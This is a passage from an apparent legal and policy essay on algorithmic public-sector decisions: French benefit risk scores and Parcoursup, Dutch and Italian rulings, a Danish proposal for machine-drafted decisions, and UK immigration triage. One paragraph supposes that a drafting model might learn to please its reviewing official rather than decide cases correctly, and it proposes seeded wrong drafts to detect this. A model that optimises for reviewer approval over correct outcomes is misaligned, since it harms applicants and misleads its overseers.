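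The duty to explain is a more serious obstacle. Freezing a model lets the authority recalculate a score, but does not help anyone understand it. A frozen neural network could therefore comply with the ban and still be unlawful as the sole basis for a decision. If the nursery formula instead changed the points for waiting time automatically every night to match demand, the town could explain it easily, but would break the ban unless someone approved the changes.

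The court did not say how thorough this approval must be. A manager could check that a retrained model still predicts well, or could study how its results for particular claimants had changed. Only the second check would help the manager explain a decision, so it fits the court's reasoning better.

A score can also change even when none of the models behind it do. The national family-benefits fund, Cnaf, uses a risk score to choose which households to check. According to minutes from Cnaf (2025), it planned to combine two models from January 2026 to March 2027 because a reform in March 2025 had introduced prefilled income declarations. The score covers the previous two years, and the newer model gets more weight as more of that period falls after the reform.

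Suppose the old model gives a household 0.40 and the new one 0.70. In January 2026, ten of the previous 24 months fall after the reform:

Score = (14/24 × 0.40) + (10/24 × 0.70) = 0.525

A year later, 22 months after the reform, the same two results give a score of 0.675. This schedule is a rule that Cnaf set in advance, so it seems compatible with the ban. But anyone recalculating a household's score would need both models and the month.

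### Parcoursup: an open matching procedure and closed rankings

French school-leavers apply to university through Parcoursup, a national platform. Each applicant lists up to ten choices without ranking them. Each course then ranks its applicants, and the platform makes offers in that order. Tajouri and colleagues trace the method to the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which matches two groups according to their preferences.

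In a simplified example, a law course and a psychology course have one place each. The law course ranks Inès first, then Karim, then Léa. The psychology course ranks Inès first, then Léa, then Karim. Both courses offer Inès a place and she accepts law, so the platform offers psychology to Léa and Karim gets nothing. Anyone with the rankings and Inès's choice can repeat these steps on paper. The steps fully explain how the platform produced Karim's result, but he will want to know why both courses ranked someone else above him.

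When a course was oversubscribed, the previous platform sometimes chose between applicants of equal merit by lottery. The lottery was very easy to explain, but in December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that it had no legal basis.

Under Parcoursup, universities may rank applicants with the ministry's tool or their own. Most use the ministry's, which relies on marks. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective institute of political studies, built a tool that also factors in how far a pupil's marks exceed the class average. A pupil with 14 out of 20 in a class averaging 10 does better on this measure than one with 16 in a class averaging 15. The tool also favours scholarship holders and pupils from schools in a national programme to widen access. The ombudsman's report compares the candidates each tool would have put through in 2023.

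| Share of candidates put through | Institute's own tool | Ministry's tool |
|---|---|---|
| From schools in the access programme | 19% | 3% |
| Scholarship holders | 12% | 5% |
| From overseas France | 8.5% | 3.5% |

The tool's designer, Vincent Tiberj, calls this "a sociological choice". A rejected applicant could understand either ranking formula easily, and would have good reason to ask why the institute preferred one to the other.

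But the law exempts universities from the ordinary duty to disclose their ranking algorithms, to protect the secrecy of admissions committees' deliberations. Applicants can instead ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for a refusal. The students' union UNEF challenged the exemption, and the Conseil d'État referred the question in January 2020, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the exemption on the condition that, after each year's admissions, every institution publishes the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms.

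This compromise protects the committees but puts applicants at a considerable disadvantage. Someone who learns that a course considers marks and motivation can't tell whether marks count for half of the ranking or nearly all of it. The annual report helps people who apply the following year, but comes too late for those the course has just rejected.

The limits on fully automated decisions don't apply either, because the court held that a committee and the head of the institution must assess each application themselves. In 2018 the university Paris I received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and committees have about a month to assess applications. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,230 hours, or a month of full-time work for eight people. The ombudsman therefore doubts that the human assessment always takes place.

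### Which explanations justify a refusal?

Applicants and their families lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. Tajouri and colleagues examine four ways to answer rejected applicants and find that none of them works the way universities currently use them.

The platform's help service offers technical answers, which describe the matching algorithm, but applicants want to know whether a particular course was a sensible choice for them. An answer based on norms, that the system is lawful, doesn't satisfy them either. An answer based on shared values is that the platform matches people with places efficiently, but parents complain that it is dehumanising.

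The fourth answer is a conversation in which both sides can give reasons and change their minds. Tajouri and colleagues consider this the most promising of the four. They cite a student who wanted to become a notary and was turned down for a master's course despite a good record and internships in the profession. She felt that nobody had considered her plans or experience.

A conversation might have satisfied her, but universities would struggle to offer one to everyone. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 conversations would take one person about seven weeks. Persuasion also has limits once a course is full, because admitting one applicant would mean refusing another who isn't part of the conversation.

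A more modest improvement would be to tell refused students the real reason. The rules forbid master's courses from selecting by grades, but one director of a law programme admitted to doing so. The master's platform records a refused student's level as "satisfactory" and that of the admitted students as "excellent". This gives the student a respectable reason but hides how the course chose. If she knew that the course had ranked applicants by grades, she could argue that the refusal was unlawful.

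### The Dutch and Italian courts

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered AERIUS, a program the government used to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature sites. The results helped to decide who got a permit. The court worried that people who could not check the program would be at a disadvantage in a legal dispute. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked, so that outsiders could check them.

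This standard suits a program like AERIUS, which uses stated assumptions about the physical world. An opponent can challenge the figure for how much ammonia a cow emits, for example, and recalculate the result. Part of the standard also works for opaque models. Rotterdam's officials could have published their decision to treat honest mistakes and deliberate fraud as the same outcome, even though nobody could follow the model's 500 decision trees. The training records would have been harder to publish because they describe real people. Even full publication would not have told a welfare recipient why she scored highly, although her lawyer might have found a fault in the whole system.

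In April 2019, Italy's Council of State decided the case of teachers whom software had assigned, under a national recruitment plan, to provinces far from home and to a level of school they had not chosen. The court approved of automation for large numbers of routine decisions, but held that the algorithm must be knowable. This covers who designed it and how, how it decides, its priorities and the data it uses. The teachers won because nobody could tell them why the software had given them those posts, given their place in the ranking.

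The court also required the authority to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it. This should be possible for teacher postings, because the software was supposed to apply existing rules about rankings and preferences. The requirement is much harder to meet with a learned model. Rotterdam could have translated a decision tree into ordinary Dutch, but no legal rule made sending more than 11.5 emails a reason for greater suspicion.

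### The family-benefit risk score

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn Cnaf's refusal to abandon its risk score, according to the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants. By early 2026, ten more organisations had joined the case, and the court had not yet ruled. In January, the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reported that the written stage would end that month and that the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's highest court.

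Cnaf had long kept the algorithm secret. The commission that advises on access to official documents supported this because knowing the variables and their weights might help people cheat, but it favoured releasing the variables from models no longer in use. On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the source code of its new model, which it presents as more transparent in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). Five days later, Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

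Before 2026, Cnaf scored people with a model from 2018, and the new code doesn't show how that model worked. La Quadrature du Net asked for the older model on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its next submission. Publishing the code also doesn't settle whether the scoring is fair. Cnaf acknowledged in an internal 2025 study that the algorithm had discriminatory effects, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

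According to Cnaf's own minutes, a household becomes 2.9 times as likely to be selected for checks by the score if it reports an income €150 below the prefilled figure in at least two quarterly declarations. In the minutes, such corrections are described as rare and usually wrong, which may explain the pattern. But a household that is right to correct the figure faces the same increase.

Individual claimants have had little success in court. Ducros and colleagues studied 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that dealt with the duty to mention an algorithm. All but two concerned social benefits, and most involved challenges to repayment demands. Only one claimant won on this point, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise cancelled a demand to repay housing benefit because the demand lacked the required notice.

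The other courts usually reasoned that the algorithm was not the basis for the repayment demand, because the score only selects a household for a check and an official issues the demand afterwards. This is reasonable if the official finds a real overpayment, since the household owes the money however it was selected. But the reasoning also means that nobody has to justify the selection. In five judgments, the courts faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm was involved, although only the authority could have told them.

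The SCHUFA ruling might change this, because a score can itself be a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. In November 2025 a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee saw a "real risk" that a court would treat a decisive score as a decision, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). If the selection is a fully automated decision, the 2018 constitutional ruling would bar Cnaf from making it with an algorithm whose workings it must keep secret. Ducros and colleagues add that a court ruling that the score is a decision would not make the score and the repayment demand a single decision. They suggest that claimants challenge the selection directly.

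### What the limits cost

Restrictions like these may deprive the public of more accurate and consistent decisions. The ombudsman accepts that algorithms can use more information than officials do, and can reduce arbitrary treatment and discrimination. Using algorithms can also force an authority to write down criteria that it used to apply in private, as with the allocation of nursery places.

The ban itself probably reduces accuracy only slightly. A model that relearned its rules every night might adjust to the effects of a factory closure on jobseekers sooner than one that the office updates every three months, but the office can approve updates more often if the delay matters. The duties to explain and disclose could reduce accuracy more, because they may rule out an opaque model even if it predicts better. The loss depends on whether an interpretable model can do the same job, and Rudin's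 work suggests that it often can when the data are a table of facts. Some scholars would avoid the loss by leaving the model closed and relying on the existing duty to give reasons.

Consistency is an argument for the ban. If a system changes its rules overnight, two people with identical files can get different decisions a day apart. French law allows fixed formulas, which would treat them alike. The objection to the ban is stronger if an authority responds to the law by abandoning algorithms and returning to officials' unrecorded judgment, which may be less consistent and no easier to explain.

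Cnaf reports that family-benefit offices detected more than €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover all of the offices' anti-fraud work, not only the checks prompted by Cnaf's score. To show how much more fraud would go undetected under a stricter rule, Cnaf would have to compare its score with a simpler one and with random checks.

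## A Danish proposal: judging the reasons and leaving the model closed

French law could force an authority to give up its most accurate model because nobody can explain how it works. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, three scholars in Copenhagen, argue that the authority could keep the model. They say administrative law has never required anyone to explain how a decision-maker's mind works, and need not require this for machines. The authority would have to give each applicant proper legal reasons, which a senior official would judge without looking inside the model.

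### The parent and the sick child

The proposal's example involves a Danish law under which municipalities compensate parents for earnings they lose by caring for a child at home. The child must have a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness. Care at home must be necessary, and a parent must be the most suitable person to provide it. In the example, a parent applies and the municipality refuses because it does not consider the child's illness serious enough.

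To give legal reasons, the municipality has to name the provision it applied, state the relevant facts and explain how the provision applies to them. It might compare the child's symptoms with a checklist, or explain how the illness differs from conditions that qualify. The parent could then dispute the medical facts or the municipality's reading of "serious".

A causal explanation would instead describe what caused the decision, down to the activity in the caseworker's brain. It would not help the parent, because nothing in it connects her child's illness to the statutory test. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt note that the law does not require such an explanation, which is similar to a point Górski made about judges. They think a model's mathematics is just as irrelevant. They looked at Danish, German, French, British and EU law and found no general duty to make a decision-maker fully transparent,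 although officials owe fuller reasons when a decision has serious effects or leaves them wide discretion. In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) sums up the standard for machines as human reason-giving, "no more, no less".

The comparison with neurology is a good argument against sending people source code or thousands of weights, but a weaker one against answering simpler causal questions. If a caseworker refused the parent for being rude on the phone, that is also a cause of the decision, and a court would want to know it. Danish law requires the stated reasons to be truthful. The EU's institutions have a similar duty to state the considerations of fact and law "which determined the decision". Both rules concern how the decision was actually made, so a good argument for the outcome may not satisfy them.

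### Two ways to combine human and machine drafts

The proposal is meant for decisions, such as those on benefit applications and consumer complaints, that officials make from written files with the help of many similar past cases. The machine would write drafts, as a language model now does for unemployment appeals in Nevada, and a senior official would finalise and sign every decision.

In one design, the office randomly divides its cases into two halves. A model drafts the decisions in one half, and caseworkers draft the rest. The office regularly retrains the model on the final versions of all the decisions.

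This is meant to keep the model from repeating outdated decisions. Suppose doctors now regard a certain condition as much more disabling than they once did. A model that stopped learning before the change would go on refusing these families. A model that learned from its own decisions could become even more one-sided. Say the municipality refused 90 of the last 100 applications for this condition, and the model refuses whenever most earlier applications were refused. If it drafts all 100 new decisions each year, and the official signs them unchanged and they join the training data, refusals rise to 95 percent of that data after one year and 96.7 percent after two.

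Caseworkers can notice that medical opinion has changed, and their half of the cases should bring the new practice into the data, but not enough to change the model's answer. Suppose they refuse only 20 of their 50 applicants while the machine refuses all 50 of its applicants. Then 70 of the 100 new decisions are refusals, and the model never changes its answer. Even if the caseworkers refused only one applicant, refusals would outnumber approvals by 51 to 49. With a model this crude, the design works only if the senior official corrects many of the machine's drafts, or if the office trains the model only on the cases that people drafted.

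Dividing the cases at random should also make the two halves alike. If the municipality refuses 60 percent of foreign-born parents in the machine's half and 40 percent in the caseworkers' half, and both groups are large, the machine's drafts are the likely cause. An office that gave the machine only easy cases could not draw this conclusion. The comparison would not reveal any bias that the caseworkers share with the machine.

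The other design is the "administrative Turing test". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by having a judge exchange written messages with the machine and a person, and try to tell which was which. In the administrative version, a caseworker and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. The senior official, who is not told who wrote which draft, picks the one that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the applicant, then finalises that draft. The office adds the result to the training data.

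Slosser calls this concealment "author blindness". It prevents the official from favouring or rejecting a draft because a machine wrote it. Two drafts with opposite outcomes should also make her think harder than a single recommendation would. Busy officials may simply accept a single recommendation, which is a danger in British immigration enforcement.

Running the test on every case would take a lot of staff time. A caseworker might need three hours to write a draft, for example, and the senior official might need 20 minutes to review one.

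| Way of working | Staff time for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers draft everything | 3,333 hours |
| Machine drafts a random half | 1,833 hours |
| Turing test in every case | 3,667 hours |

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt allow offices to combine the designs. The sensible combination would be to divide most of the caseload at random and run the Turing test on a sample.

Slosser acknowledges several weaknesses. Harder cases may need a higher standard of explanation. People may distrust a letter from a machine even if it is word for word what an official would have written. And if machines only have to match current practice, authorities may never improve on it. This last problem is serious because a program could match a typical refusal letter without processing the child's medical records. Slosser describes such a letter as standard text about the rules, a vague sentence about not meeting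 the criteria, and instructions for appealing.

### Reasons that someone actually considered

The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) raise the main objection in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They agree that brain chemistry is irrelevant to the law. But they argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the ones the decision-maker actually acted on, and that an opaque model can't provide them.

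They illustrate the idea with a lactose-intolerant woman who turns down a piece of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. She has a motivating reason to refuse the cake but no normative reason, since it wouldn't harm her.

Courts sometimes require the real reason for a decision, not just a good argument for it. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Court looked for the Secretary of Commerce's real reason, because agencies have to offer "genuine justifications", and concluded that the official reason, enforcing voting-rights law, appeared to be contrived.

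Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that officials can lie or deceive themselves. But people can question an official, compare her answers with the file and criticise her reasoning, because they reason much as she does. An American court can also look behind the official record if there are strong signs of bad faith. A model can't act in bad faith, so this safeguard can't expose its mistakes.

Explaining how developers built and tested the model would not solve the problem either. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an administrator who refuses a man a benefit and, when he asks why, tells him only who appointed her, under which law, and how carefully she avoids bias. He may believe all of it and still not know why she refused him.

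An authority might reply that the model's accuracy is a good enough reason to rely on it. Legal theorists call this a second-order reason, because it concerns which considerations to act on and is not a fact about the applicant's case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept such reasons when the evidence runs out and an authority has to choose anyway. A model's prediction is different because it supposedly rests on evidence that one outcome is more likely than another. The authority acts on that evidence but can't tell the applicant what it is.

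They do not want to ban opaque models, but they argue that using one has a "normative cost", which better predictions may outweigh. They also worry that if enough public decisions depend on predictions nobody can follow, people may come to experience government as mysterious, even if it is more accurate than before.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) replies to the criticism but overstates it as an argument against using such models at all. Their main point is that a reason can justify a decision whether or not it motivated anyone. An official's true motive may have nothing to do with the law, and people often invent explanations for their choices afterwards. Slosser and Olsen see this as one of the main reasons the law requires decisions to be explainable and reviewable. They add that if any motivation matters, it is the institution's.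 An official defending the decision to refuse the parent should explain the municipality's reasons, not her own feelings.

They are right about institutions, but this does not answer the objection, because an institution can also misstate its reasons, as the census case shows.

The Danish designs answer much of the objection if the senior official makes the decision herself. Suppose she reads the medical file, agrees with the draft's argument and would have rejected the draft had she disagreed. The argument is then her own reason, whoever wrote it, and the parent's lawyer can question her about it. Her position is similar to that of a judge who signs an opinion that a clerk drafted. But if the official signs because the draft reads well, nobody has considered whether the child is seriously ill.

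### A lawful reason for a discriminatory refusal

Slosser and Olsen want the law to examine the decision rather than the decision-maker. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, starts from the same idea but concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation. To judge an explanation, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins thinks a programmer could then write those considerations into ordinary software.

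In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) disagree with that conclusion. A law school might be certain that only college grades and an admission test should count, but not know how best to combine them. A model could work that out. They argue that people can trust such a model without an explanation if it is reliable and there are good normative reasons for what it does.

They compare this to an American appeal court, which considers whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound. Even if the appeal judges suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is biased towards the police, they review the reasons in the opinion, not the judge's psychology.

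Suppose 200 parents apply to a municipality, and a reasonable official could grant or refuse any of the applications because the children's illnesses are borderline. Half of the parents were born in Denmark and half abroad, and the illnesses are equally severe in both groups. A model trained on past decisions drafts refusals for 30 of the Danish-born parents and 60 of the foreign-born. Every refusal cites the right provision, describes the illness accurately and gives a reasonable argument that it is not serious enough.

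Each of the 60 letters is convincing on its own. But if the model had refused foreign-born parents at the same rate as other parents, only about 30 foreign-born parents would have received a letter. The other 30 or so lost their compensation because of a discriminatory pattern, and readers cannot tell from the letters which parents they are. An appeal body that considered only the reasons in each letter could uphold all 60 refusals.

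Babic and colleagues have a partial answer, because they would also examine the overall results. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify ranking Tom, one of the Black patients, 57th. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be sound if the White patients are sicker, but not if staff are failing to recognise illness in Black patients.

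The same approach would expose the municipality's gap of 60 refusals against 30. But a parent can't see that gap from her own letter, so somebody has to collect the figures. To explain the gap, that person would also have to find out what caused the decisions.

Babic and colleagues also weaken their argument by accepting, in a footnote, that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribe matters because of how the judge reached the decision, even though it doesn't change the facts of the case or the quality of the written reasons. They call this an extreme exception, but a refusal because of someone's origin seems to belong in the same category. If the law forbids an authority to treat a parent worse because she was born abroad, a respectable argument that played no part in the refusal should not justify it. Good normative reasons are therefore necessary, but they are not enough when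 the real reason may be a forbidden one.

They are also more sceptical than the Danish scholars of automating the written justification, because facts about the world, or about what most people believe, can't determine which values should come first. This matters little when a parent has forgotten to send a doctor's certificate, but much more when someone has to decide how ill a child must be before the public should pay for a parent to stay at home.

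### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

Rotterdam's investigators could follow hunches that nobody could trace, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a model. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque models overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher's claim that human credit checkers rely heavily on their first few seconds with an applicant, which gives well-dressed applicants a better chance than dishevelled ones. A loan officer swayed by appearance may sincerely believe that she decided on the applicant's finances.

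Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But they want explanations to refer to beliefs and goals, like the reasons people give each other, rather than to a program's internal workings. They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict many of its moves by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, without understanding its circuits.

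Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks their case into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second, which is easier to challenge. Two processes can be equally obscure and both need improving, and one may be much easier to improve.

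*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard partly on this ground. Its example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That describes what happened, but an engineer trying to prevent another crash would need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

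They argue that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, which Zerilli and colleagues also accept. Engineers can usually inspect and change a program more easily than a brain, so more transparency is feasible for programs. Engineers also choose how a program works, so they bear more responsibility for its decisions than for those of other people.

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear who needs the explanation. The parent needs legal reasons for the decision, whether a person or a machine assessed her claim. An engineer or auditor needs to know how the system behaves, and perhaps how its developers designed it. The municipality can give the parent her reasons in an ordinary letter and still let an auditor test the model, as the journalists tested Rotterdam's.

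Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, suggests what to test. Zerilli argues that an explanation can justify an automated decision without being complete or following the model's actual calculations. Often it only needs to give the kind of reasons people give for their own decisions and let people track the system's behaviour.

An auditor could check this without opening the model. Suppose the municipality refuses a parent because her child's illness is not serious enough. If that explanation matches the model's behaviour, the model should approve the same file with much worse symptoms, and should still refuse it if only the parent's birthplace changes. The auditor may also have to change facts that reveal her birthplace indirectly, such as her first language. If these birthplace changes turned 30 of the 60 refusals into approvals, the municipality would know that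 its letters had left out a decisive factor. This test is stricter than any caseworkers face, but it takes little work and catches false reasons that a well-written letter can hide.

### What makes a decision letter seem fair

Slosser worried that people might not accept a machine's reasons even if they were as good as an official's. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. They recruited 4,250 people to match the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read descriptions of three imaginary applicants: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who needed a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course in psychology.

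The researchers had some participants read decisions signed by an official and others read decisions that the authority described as fully automated. In both groups, the letters gave one of five levels of reasons. The letter refusing the mother a place, for example, might give no reason, mention only the "applicable regulations", or set out the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home. It might also add to those criteria either that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

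Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points this average rose compared with a letter that gave no reasons, across all three cases and after adjusting for participants' backgrounds.

| Reasons in the letter | Official decided | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of regulations only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
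| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and why this applicant was unsuccessful | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Participants rated officials' decisions as fairer overall, but the difference was smaller when the letter gave individual reasons. It was more than 0.47 points with each of the three less specific letters and 0.17 or 0.21 with the two individual ones. The difference almost disappeared for the master's course but remained clear for daycare.

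This suggests that good letters can overcome much of people's distrust of automated decisions, which is encouraging for the Danish proposal. But the cases were simple. Checking whether a daycare centre has a free place doesn't take the judgement needed to decide whether an illness is serious. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that their results may not carry over to decisions that involve discretion. They also point out that German law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, which is a double standard in favour of automation.

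The experiment also shows why a convincing reason is not evidence of a sound decision. The mother was refused in every version, and only the letter changed. Participants couldn't check whether the daycare centres were really full, so they couldn't have told a false letter from a true one. Even the empty reference to regulations raised the ratings. When an official decided on the master's application, this reference raised them about as much as individual reasons did and more than the actual admission criteria, possibly because the criteria were long. Babic and colleagues warn that a justification can become "a sort of opiate for the masses" that makes people accept a decision without improving it.

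The senior official in the administrative Turing test has advantages over these participants, because she knows the law and can open the file. But she chooses the more convincing draft, and the office trains the model on her choices. The model may therefore get better at writing drafts that she likes without getting better at deciding cases. To check this, the office could take 40 old cases whose correct outcome it knows, change one important fact in each machine draft so that the draft reaches the wrong result, and mix these drafts into her normal work. If she signs 30 of them, the test is measuring how well the machine writes.

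## British immigration enforcement: officials who accept a recommendation

The Danish proposal depends on a senior official who reads the file and adopts the draft's argument as her own. Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, gives its immigration staff less reason to do that. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) program recommends which cases they should look at next and what action to consider. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation but, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, must explain their decision only when they reject one.

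### What IPIC recommends

Privacy International, a campaign group, learned this from internal documents it obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The Home Office's own account comes from the *Decision notice* (2024) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The ICO had to decide how much of the material the department could keep secret.

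IPIC runs on what the Home Office calls business rules. Each rule selects the records that meet certain conditions, puts them in order of priority and suggests the next action to consider. Managers can narrow the list. The department developed the rules itself and told the ICO that the tool "is not trained", so it apparently doesn't learn from past cases. The real rules are secret, but a hypothetical one might recommend considering a man's return if the Home Office has refused his asylum claim, he has no appeal pending and his passport is on file. An official who had that rule and the man's file could check the recommendation in a few minutes.

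IPIC's rules might therefore be quite easy to follow if the Home Office released them, unlike Rotterdam's model, which nobody could reason through even after the city released it.

According to Privacy International, the data include sensitive information about people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and data from the GPS tags that some of them wear as a condition of immigration bail. The group also found that the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, returns (the department's word for deportations) and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens stayed in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use IPIC to decide on removal directions, bail, bail conditions or applications to enter or stay in Britain.

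These accounts may be compatible, because a program can recommend that somebody review a man's GPS tag without recommending that he keep it. The ICO read the unredacted documents and accepted the Home Office's description. But the Home Office also said that the requester's list of decisions did not cover all immigration casework, and it would not say which other decisions the tool is used for.

The Home Office defended the secrecy by arguing that people who knew how the tool ranks cases could make sure theirs ranked low. The complainant replied that knowing what the tool recommends would not be enough, because a migrant would also need to know how much each factor counts and be able to change those factors. This reply is convincing about the list of decisions, but weaker about the conditions in a rule. A migrant who knew that having a passport on file would raise his ranking might make sure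 his was not on file. The ICO sided with the Home Office on all the remaining redactions.

Privacy International later complained to the ICO that IPIC and a second tool, which deals with electronic monitoring, break privacy law. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office could be banned from unlawfully using algorithms to recommend deportations. IPIC still seems to be in use. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, includes it in an October list of AI tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

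### A reason to reject, none to accept

Privacy International also found in the documents that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. It fears that staff with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations because rejecting them is more work. The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject.

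In an invented example, two officials each receive 100 recommendations, ten of which rest on an error in the person's record. The careful official spends ten minutes on every file, rejects the ten bad recommendations and spends five minutes explaining each rejection, which takes 17.5 hours in total. The hasty official spends one minute on each file and accepts every recommendation, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. The explanations account for only 50 minutes of the difference, and reading the files accounts for the rest. Having to explain rejections is therefore probably not the main temptation to accept everything, but it could affect a close case, because an official who has read a file and is still unsure can finish sooner by accepting.

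The more serious problem is that the officials' records contain no human reasoning for anyone to follow, check or dispute. Both officials accepted the 90 sound recommendations, and their records of those cases are identical, although only one of them read the files. The ten people whose recommendations the hasty official wrongly accepted have the same record as everyone else. If one of them complains, a supervisor can rerun the rule and confirm that it picked him, but can't tell whether the official noticed the error, considered it unimportant or never opened the file.

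Hasty acceptance also makes it harder for the department to find rules that pick the wrong people. Written rejections help reveal these rules, but only when an official catches the mistake. If hasty officials handle most of the cases, a bad rule will produce few rejections and appear to work well.

The Home Office can reasonably argue that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The department also says that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. Accepting a recommendation without giving reasons does little harm to the final decision if a later official examines the case afresh and writes proper reasons, but it does more harm if the later step is only data entry. Even a well-reasoned removal notice would not explain why the Home Office acted on this person's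 case before thousands of others. French claimants faced the same lack of explanation when they challenged a family-benefits score.

Requiring a full explanation for every acceptance would probably produce a lot of copied text. It would be better to require one line naming the fact in the file that makes the action appropriate. Writing these lines, at half a minute each, would add 45 minutes to the careful official's 17.5 hours. The hasty official would have to open the files to find the facts, or invent them, and a supervisor could check a sample.

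### Do officials defer to machines?

In three experiments in the Netherlands, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants made a decision with the help of advice that was identical except for its source. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

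The second experiment also showed that people followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about someone's group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to bias.

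These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to experts, but they don't show that officials review advice carefully. People could follow an algorithm and an expert equally often and still trust both too much. The participants also had no backlog to clear, and they weren't working under a rule that required them to justify rejecting advice but not accepting it.

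Showing an official why the program made its recommendation can make the official less likely to catch its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people work on tasks such as law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found conditions in which explanations do help. They ran five studies with 731 people, and most of the studies involved finding the way out of a maze with a simulated AI. Whether people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn by being right. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against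 the benefit, and that explanations often fail because they don't make checking easier.

The maze finding fits the problem with IPIC well, although a maze is very different from an immigration file. An explanation such as "high priority because of case history" would give the official a reason to agree but nothing to check. If the screen instead showed "no appeal pending, according to a record last updated in March", she could check the entry most likely to be wrong. She might still not do so if accepting the recommendation remained the quickest way to clear her list.

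### The safeguards that stop when a person joins in

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data-protection regulation has given people four safeguards when a significant decision uses personal data and rests solely on automated processing. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person.

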